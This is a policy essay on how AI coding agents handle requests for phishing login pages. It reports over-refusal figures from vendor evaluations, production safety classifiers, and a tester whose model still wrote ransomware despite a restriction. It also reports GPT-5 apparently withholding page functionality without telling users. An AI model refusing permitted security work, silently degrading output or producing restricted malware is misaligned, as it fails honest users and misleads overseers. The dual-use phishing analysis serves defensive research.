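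A model can also improve on both measures at once. Mythos 5 refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 and helped with more permitted ones, and Haiku 5.5 beat its predecessor on both by a wide margin. Among the most recent models, though, Anthropic seems to have leaned towards helping. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate of those evaluated and refused malicious ones at the lowest. In the October figures, it refused 81.0% of malicious requests, compared with 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1.

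The figures can be compared only with others published on the same date. Sonnet 5 failed to help with 8.4% of the permitted requests in June and 3.1% in September, and Anthropic attributes such changes to updates in the evaluation. The earliest results for Mythos Preview are even harder to compare. *Claude Code*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, reports 96.7% and 92.8% for Mythos Preview, and 80.9% and 97.5% for Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 an extra reminder connected to its file tool, which Mythos Preview didn't have.

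The set is also small, with only 61 requests. A model that always refuses one permitted request loses 1.6 points, so the gap between 90.3% and 90.7% is not meaningful, and Sonnet 5's failures in June amount to about five requests.

Anthropic doesn't report phishing separately, and none of its examples from either set involves a phishing page. Even a separate figure would leave out the hardest case, where the insurer's security manager and the thief send the same request. Anthropic has decided in advance which requests the model should refuse, but this one belongs in both sets. A model could score 100% on each set without having a good answer to it.

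### Safeguards outside the model

Users run into more blocks than these results suggest, because Anthropic tests the model without the extra safeguards it may add in production. On Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 that anyone can use, a detector screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activity. It passes anything that looks like security work to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic built this system to block dual-use work that is more useful to attackers than to defenders. Red teams do a lot of that work, so even honest ones can expect to be interrupted.

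When a request is blocked, most interfaces have the older Opus 4.8 answer it instead. That is a real loss for someone hunting for a subtle software flaw. It matters less for a login page, which is simple enough that Opus 4.8 could presumably build it almost as well if it didn't refuse.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The rate for security professionals could be much higher, since most sessions have nothing to do with security. If security professionals accounted for 2% of sessions, the safeguards could interrupt half of those sessions and add only one percentage point to the average.

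Anthropic has since loosened some restrictions. Starting in July with Opus 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), it let users at every access level search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have and attackers often don't. Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs. To measure how the changes affected defenders, Anthropic sampled real security sessions from two older models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

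Real sessions are a better guide to the cost than 61 requests written for a test. But a grader looking for purely defensive work might well leave out a staff phishing exercise, because it is an attack even if its purpose is defensive.

More people now encounter these safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the first model in the cheaper Sonnet line to launch with safeguards like those on the company's most capable models. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin while it works on reducing false alarms, accepting that this will block some honest users.

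### One tester's experience

Graham Helton, who writes about red-team work, ran into an earlier version of these blocks in April 2026 (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). He had asked Claude Code to help identify interesting patterns in some new settings for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. Claude Code replied that the request appeared to violate the usage policy and linked to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program. A few days after he applied, Anthropic approved him for dual-use security work, but not for activities such as writing ransomware.

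Helton then found that Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, would write ransomware anyway. He concluded that the verification process "wasn't exactly robust" and that the remaining restriction was closer to a suggestion than a security control. The check had delayed him by a few days without protecting anyone on the point he tested.

This is one case, from the programme's first weeks. Anthropic has since introduced a stricter check for red-team work. It should be harder for a criminal to pass, but it also takes longer, and a tester can't use an approval that arrives after the engagement has ended.

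Helton compares the programme to the identity checks that banks run on customers, which US law backs by making banks liable for ignoring what their customers do. He can't tell whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection against a lawsuit by the victim of an AI-assisted attack. The motive matters to defenders because a company worried mainly about lawsuits would refuse too much. A victim might sue it over a phishing page it built, but a charity that was refused one is unlikely to sue.

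### Independent studies of over-refusal

Much less evidence comes from outside the AI companies. Campbell and colleagues' collection from student teams is still the largest set of real defensive requests. The models refused these teams more often when the students mentioned that they had permission. Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, which are among the most urgent jobs for a team whose network is under attack. Neither task involves deceiving anyone, and the models seem to have reacted to security vocabulary that defenders and attackers share.

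Newer models do better on ordinary questions. Those that Yang and colleagues tested almost always helped when asked a harmless security question directly. In Anthropic's September tests, Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of harmless requests across 16 policy areas when developers used it without added instructions. In Claude Code, it didn't help with 3.1% of permitted security requests. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but over-refusal seems to have become rare in general and is still noticeable in security work.

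No study seems to have measured how often coding agents refuse people who have permission to run a phishing exercise. The closest evidence comes from tests in which the prompts falsely claimed permission. An agent that accepted a false claim would probably have accepted a true one. If so, most of the agents that Malloy and Bissyande tested would have tried to help a real instructor, whose main problem would have been code that didn't work.

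### Phishing exercises as training

Two large trials suggest that simulated phishing, at least in the form most companies use, does not make employees much better at spotting real attacks. This weakens the argument that an agent would do serious harm by hindering such simulations.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at the University of California San Diego's health system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. They randomly assigned employees to groups that got different kinds of training after clicking a phishing link, or to a control group that got none. Across the campaigns, trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The researchers also found no significant relationship between having recently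 completed the mandatory annual security course and failing a simulation.

If a phishing email would fool 1,000 people in an organisation of 10,000, training with this effect would cut that number to 830. The reduction would make little difference to an intruder who needs only one working password.

In over three-quarters of cases, employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and in about a third they closed it immediately. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they chose to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with. For some of the static lessons, people who completed more of them did worse.

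The choice of message affected click rates far more than the training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked one about a change to the organisation's holiday policy. A falling click rate may therefore only mean that a manager chose less enticing emails.

The other trial lasted longer and had a more worrying result. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich worked with a company for 15 months and sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 of its employees during their normal work. They recorded clicks and later actions, such as submitting a password. Some employees who fell for an email were sent to a page that explained what they had missed and offered further training. The researchers found that this did not make employees more resilient and could make them more susceptible. One possible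 reason is that employees took the training as a sign that their employer was protecting them.

Each trial took place in a single organisation, and the San Diego trial measured failures in simulations, not real break-ins. The control groups also received the simulated phishing emails, so the trials measured the effect of the lesson but not whether the emails themselves make people warier. Better training might have a larger effect. But the measured benefit of ordinary awareness training is close to zero, and a company that wants a custom page for it can get a standard page from a platform instead.

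### Phishing exercises as a test

A phishing exercise can be worth running even if employees learn nothing from the lesson, because it can show whether an organisation's other defences work. The ETH Zurich trial has the best evidence for this. The researchers gave employees a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages, and found that the reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. The extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting throughout the trial. Warnings attached to suspicious emails also worked well.

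If a phishing email reaches 2,000 employees and only 5% report it, the security team still gets 100 reports, and it needs just one early enough to delete the email from the other inboxes. Training with the San Diego effect would have prevented about 34 failures among the same employees. An exercise could therefore be worth more than years of lessons if it reveals that nobody reads the reports.

A company mostly needs a convincing email to test whether employees report phishing. Employees can report a message without following its link, and the security team's response doesn't depend on how closely the linked page resembles a bank's.

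A security manager may also want to test technical defences, such as whether the company's filters would detect a new phishing page, or whether a stolen password would get an intruder past the second login step. Standard simulations are a poor test of the filters because customers usually have to let the simulation platform's messages through. A page from a well-known kit isn't much better, since security companies may already recognise it. The manager needs a page that is new to the filters, which a coding agent can make.

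Custom phishing pages are most useful to defenders for testing technical defences, where platforms are the poorest substitute. But thieves also want pages that filters don't recognise.

A static copy can show the manager whether filters catch an unfamiliar page, but not whether the company's logins would withstand a service like VoidProxy, which passes what the employee types to the real site. A red team needs more specialised software to test that.

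Defenders also need far fewer pages than criminals do. A security team that runs four such tests a year and spends an extra 4.75 hours copying each page by hand loses 19 hours a year to refusals. A criminal who attacks one small company after another, and makes eight pages a week by hand, would save 38 hours a week with an agent's help. Refusals therefore take much less time from one team than from one criminal, but the totals depend on how many of each are refused. If agents refuse 100 honest teams for every such criminal, the teams together lose 1,900 hours a year, about the same as the criminal would have saved.

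### Who pays

Large in-house teams lose the least from refusals and checks because they can write a phishing page themselves, and many could meet the requirements for verified access. A large insurer's red team might spend an afternoon writing a page after one refusal, then lose almost no time to the next because it can reuse that page.

Refusals hurt small testing firms more because they often work for a fixed price. If a firm has sold a 40-hour test and spends an extra 4.75 hours on the page, it loses 12% of its time on that job. A large competitor can spread those hours over dozens of clients who use the same login service. Small firms are also less likely to pass Anthropic's checks, so verification may add to the large firms' advantage.

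For an organisation with no security staff, the loss is hard to measure because the work may never happen. The charity's IT worker who gets a refusal probably won't complain to the AI company or appear in anyone's study. The trials suggest that the charity hasn't lost much if the exercise was meant as awareness training. It has lost a good deal if the exercise would have revealed that stolen passwords work without a second login step, though the IT worker could also find that out by checking the settings.

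If a coding agent refuses to build a demonstration page, a teacher has to spend an evening building it, but can usually reuse it for years. Students don't need to deceive a real person to learn how phishing works. Those who want to specialise in offensive security lose more from a refusal, because they need practice at building things and have no employer to vouch for them.

Researchers training software to detect AI-made phishing pages need thousands of examples from the models that criminals use. They can't write these by hand, because the software has to learn from pages the models made. If a model returns a generic login page when asked for a bank's, without disclosing the change, as GPT-5 often did for Ji and colleagues, the detector could be badly prepared for the pages that other models make. If every model had refused, the researchers would have had nothing to study, but there would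 also have been less need for the detector.

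## Ways to help without handing over a working phishing site

Many of the people a refusal would delay don't need a complete phishing site. A teacher needs something to show a class, and a security manager may only need a page that the company's web filters haven't encountered before. A coding agent can often help them while leaving out part of what a thief needs.

### Four features of a phishing site

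Honest work rarely needs all four of the features that a phishing site needs to steal passwords: the site imitates a brand the victim trusts, captures what the victim types, and has a public address, and somebody delivers that address to particular people.

| Purpose | Imitation | Capture | Public address | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling a company's own login page | Its own brand | Yes, by its existing login system | Its own | None |
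| Teaching a class | An invented brand will usually do | No | No | None |
| Training staff | The employer's brand or another | Only a record that someone typed | Yes | To staff |
| Testing email and web filters | Yes | No | Yes | To a test mailbox |
| Finding out what a stolen password opens | Yes | Yes | Yes | To staff |
| Training detection software | Yes | The code, but no real passwords | No | None |

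Only a red team that wants to log in with a stolen password needs a phishing site that does everything a thief's would, and only for people whose employer has agreed to the test.

A coding agent usually supplies just the imitation and the capture, while a simulation platform can supply all four features.

### A training page that discards what people type

OpenAI has trained its models to look for options between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of response: a full answer, high-level guidance that omits the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, the model's reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1.

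In a hypothetical example, a working copy of a bank's page scores 0 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, a harmless training page scores 1 and 0.6, and a bare refusal scores 1 and 0.1. The rewards are then 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to offer the training page. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, models trained this way gave safer answers to dual-use requests than models trained to refuse.

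High-level guidance is hard to apply to a website, which either works or doesn't, and it can be unsafe even in text. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. When the models answered an ambiguous request in general terms, the answer was often still unsafe because it revealed a useful mechanism or weak point. Answers were unsafe much less often when the models switched to a safer task and gave concrete help with it. The models chose how to respond, so part of the difference may come from requests that had an obvious safer version.

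Phishing pages do have one. An agent can build a page that says it is a training example and discards whatever visitors type.

Commercial phishing simulators can already imitate a login page without collecting passwords. Spambrella's *Data Entry User Password Not Collected* says the product clones any login page the customer specifies but sends only the username to its server, so the password never leaves the employee's browser. According to KnowBe4's *Phishing for Sensitive Information Landing Pages*, the company's standard pages record only that someone submitted the form, but customers who make their own pages must follow instructions to keep typed data out of the logs. Threatcop's *How do you make sure that passwords of our employees are not stored* says the senior person who approves a test can untick the box for capturing credentials. Buyers therefore can't assume that every simulation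 discards passwords.

Leaving out the code that saves what victims enter stops only thieves who can't program. Ji and colleagues counted 17,232 AI-made pages that displayed but didn't work, and 7,061 of those had a form that seemed to work but saved nothing. A programmer could fix that in minutes, and could delete a label marking the page as training even faster.

Even so, an exact copy of a bank's page would save that programmer most of the five hours of copying, while a page for an invented bank would save much less. The invented bank would suit the teacher just as well, but a red team that has to imitate a real bank couldn't use it. A visible warning label would also spoil a staff test, though trainers can put the explanation on the next page, after the employee has typed something.

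The agent should also tell the user what it has left out. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, 347 of the 1,682 GPT-5 pages that displayed (21%) redirected the visitor without recording anything, compared with 2% for GPT-4.1. The researchers don't claim to know why. If GPT-5 was withholding that function, it did so without telling the user. A thief would probably notice on the first trial run, but an honest tester might discover only after the exercise that the page had recorded nothing.

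### Sending the user to a simulation platform

An agent can decline to build the page and suggest a phishing-simulation platform instead. That lets a company run a routine exercise without giving a thief code to alter. Guardz's *Pre-Built Phishing Templates* lists emails that imitate Microsoft 365, Google and Amazon's cloud service, sent from domains that resemble the brand's own.

The suggestion is less useful to someone without a budget, because Microsoft offers its simulator only to organisations with a premium subscription, either Microsoft 365 E5 or Defender for Office 365 Plan 2. Gophish is free, but recommending it to a stranger would help a thief as much as a charity.

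Platforms also limit how far customers can adapt a test. Trend Micro lets them write their own email but makes them choose from its landing pages, "for security reasons". It warns that government and financial organisations are sensitive about the use of their logos. It also suggests that employees report suspicious emails to their own IT team before they contact the trademark owner, which should spare the owner some false alarms.

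### Generating the test inside the platform

Some platforms now have AI generators, so a customer can get a tailored test without holding a working phishing site. On KnowBe4, the customer describes the message in ordinary English and chooses its difficulty, and the AI writes the email. The platform supplies a landing page, which the customer can swap for another. KnowBe4 also requires proof of control over any domain a customer adds. The generator is an extra on one of its subscriptions, so it won't help the charity much.

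Mimecast's *Engage* describes a generator that writes a simulated phishing email in under 30 seconds and allows each customer 20 a month. It filters both the request and the result, and customers must pick the sender's address from a preset list. The AI doesn't produce pages that capture credentials, but the customer can add one afterwards in the editor, and can use a different sending method to choose any sender address. These limits therefore restrict what the AI produces much more than what a customer can run.

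Keepnet comes closest to a coding agent, because its AI generates the landing page itself from the customer's description.

A dishonest customer could still copy the wording and appearance of a generated page. But the software that sends the messages and the software that records visitors both stay on the platform's servers, so the customer would have to replace them. A programmer could do that, but copying the real login page from the web would have helped them almost as much.

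The arrangement also depends on a strict domain check. A Trend Micro troubleshooting page still includes the five-person exception for unverified customers, although the company's settings guide leaves it out. If the exception still applies, an AI generator in Trend Micro's service could help with a small spear-phishing attack.

AI companies would need to make their rules fit this arrangement. CybSafe, another training company, uses OpenAI's services for AI features that include a phishing template generator. It also requires customers to follow OpenAI's usage policies. CybSafe may have OpenAI's approval for the generator despite the ban on impersonation, but its customers can't tell from the terms. OpenAI could publicly allow platforms to generate simulated phishing if they verify domains and control the sending. It would then have to vet the platforms, but there are far fewer platforms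 than customers.

### Checks when a site goes online

An AI website builder that also hosts its customers' sites can inspect each one before anyone visits it. Andriushchenko (2025), in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*, wrote that the company's automated system was blocking about 1,000 projects a day for breaking its rules, which cover phishing and other abuses, and that staff had taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks. At that rate the system would have blocked about 14,000 projects in those two weeks, so the takedowns were about 2% of the violations Lovable caught, though the number it missed is unknown.

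Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported in May that the security firm Red Access had found sites built with Lovable that imitated Bank of America, FedEx and other brands. Lovable then began removing them. It has also arranged for Guardio to scan every site at publication.

Hosting companies run similar checks. Cloudflare describes a scanner that loads a suspicious page, collects its code and network traffic, and checks them with classifiers and against lists of known threats. A newly generated page won't be on any list, so the classifiers have to recognise it. Ji and colleagues tested a published detector that identifies brands by their logos. It flagged 53.1% of pages from real phishing kits but only 15.5% of AI-made ones, which seldom reproduced the logo. A host that combines several kinds of evidence should do better.

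Some attackers also use a harmless-looking page to lead visitors to a phishing page elsewhere, so Trend Micro recommends tools that analyse the whole chain of redirects.

Publication checks barely affect people who build ordinary websites, but they obstruct authorised testers, because a scanner can detect a fake login page but has no access to the contract that authorises it. Users who can move their files to another host can easily avoid the checks, and a coding agent that hands over a folder of code may have no publication step. Banning a user achieves little on a service like the one Unit 42 found, which published sites without verifying an email address or phone number.

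### Monitoring and account bans

AI companies can also watch for misuse and close accounts afterwards. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, caught 75% of simulated misuse by tracking everything an account had produced, compared with 45% when they judged each session alone.

Monitoring lets honest users work without a prior check, though the company may ban one of them by mistake mid-project. A banned thief keeps any page already built, so a ban matters most to a criminal who needs a new page for every target. Bans also work better if the company knows who its customers are, because a banned user can't then simply return under another name.

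### Five requests

The table shows how supporters of each policy would probably respond to five requests. People within each camp differ, so each entry is the response that best fits that camp's arguments.

| Request | Building on request | Refusing | Verified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer restyling their own company's login page | Do the work | Do the work if the project is clearly the company's | Do the work without a special check |
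| A teacher wanting an example | Build whatever the teacher asks for | Build a labelled page that discards input | Build the same labelled page |
| An in-house team testing its own staff | Build a working page | Suggest a platform | Use a platform's generator, or build the page after a check |
| A testing firm with a client's permission | Build a working page | Suggest a platform or leave the firm to write the page | Build the page after checking the firm and its permission |
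| An anonymous user wanting a named bank's page that collects passwords | Build it unless the user reveals a criminal purpose | Refuse | Refuse unless the user passes a check |

The developer's request is the easiest. The agent can change the colours and layout in the company's existing files and leave alone the code that decides where passwords go. Supporters of all three policies should accept that. They would disagree if the developer started with an empty folder and asked for a new working copy, since a thief could make the same request. A supporter of verified access could then ask for a record at the company's domain.

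For the teacher, a labelled page for an invented bank is enough for most lessons. It could show the typed text back on the screen, without saving or sending it, so that students see what a thief would receive. Such a page would have been a better answer to the invented instructor in the test by Malloy and Bissyande than a refusal or a copy of the real site, because it does little harm even if no real instructor is asking. Supporters of building on request would object only if the agent then refused a teacher who wanted something more realistic.

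All three camps can accept the in-house team using a platform for routine training, provided the staff know that tests take place. They disagree about custom tests. If the team wants to know whether its filters notice an unfamiliar page, a copy of the company's own login page that discards input is enough, and some supporters of refusal might allow it. If the team wants to log in with a stolen password, the page must also capture what is typed. An agent that builds on request would add that feature, a supporter of refusal would leave it to the team's own programmers, and a supporter of verified access would want to know who the team is and whether it controls the domain.

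Supporters of refusal, verified access and building on request disagree most about the testing firm. The firm may have a sound contract, but the agent has only the firm's word for it. For a standard exercise, the client can verify its domain on a platform and let the firm run the test there. For a custom page, a supporter of verified access would check the firm and ask for a record at the client's domain or, preferably, the client's approval of that particular test. Supporters of refusal can reply that a professional firm knows how to write a login page, and supporters of building on request that the check may take the firm longer than writing the page would have. All three groups think the firm needs its client's permission, but they disagree about whether the AI company should ask to see it.

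The anonymous user has asked for the two features that an agent can supply, with a bank's name attached. A consistent supporter of building on request would say that the user might be a red teamer, and that hosts and email filters can still stop a thief. Gretzky's refusal to tailor Evilginx to particular websites suggests that not everyone who publishes attack tools would go that far. Supporters of refusing and supporters of verified access would both turn this user down, since an anonymous user can't pass an identity check. All three groups could offer a labelled page for an invented bank, and would stop helping if the user said they planned to steal passwords.
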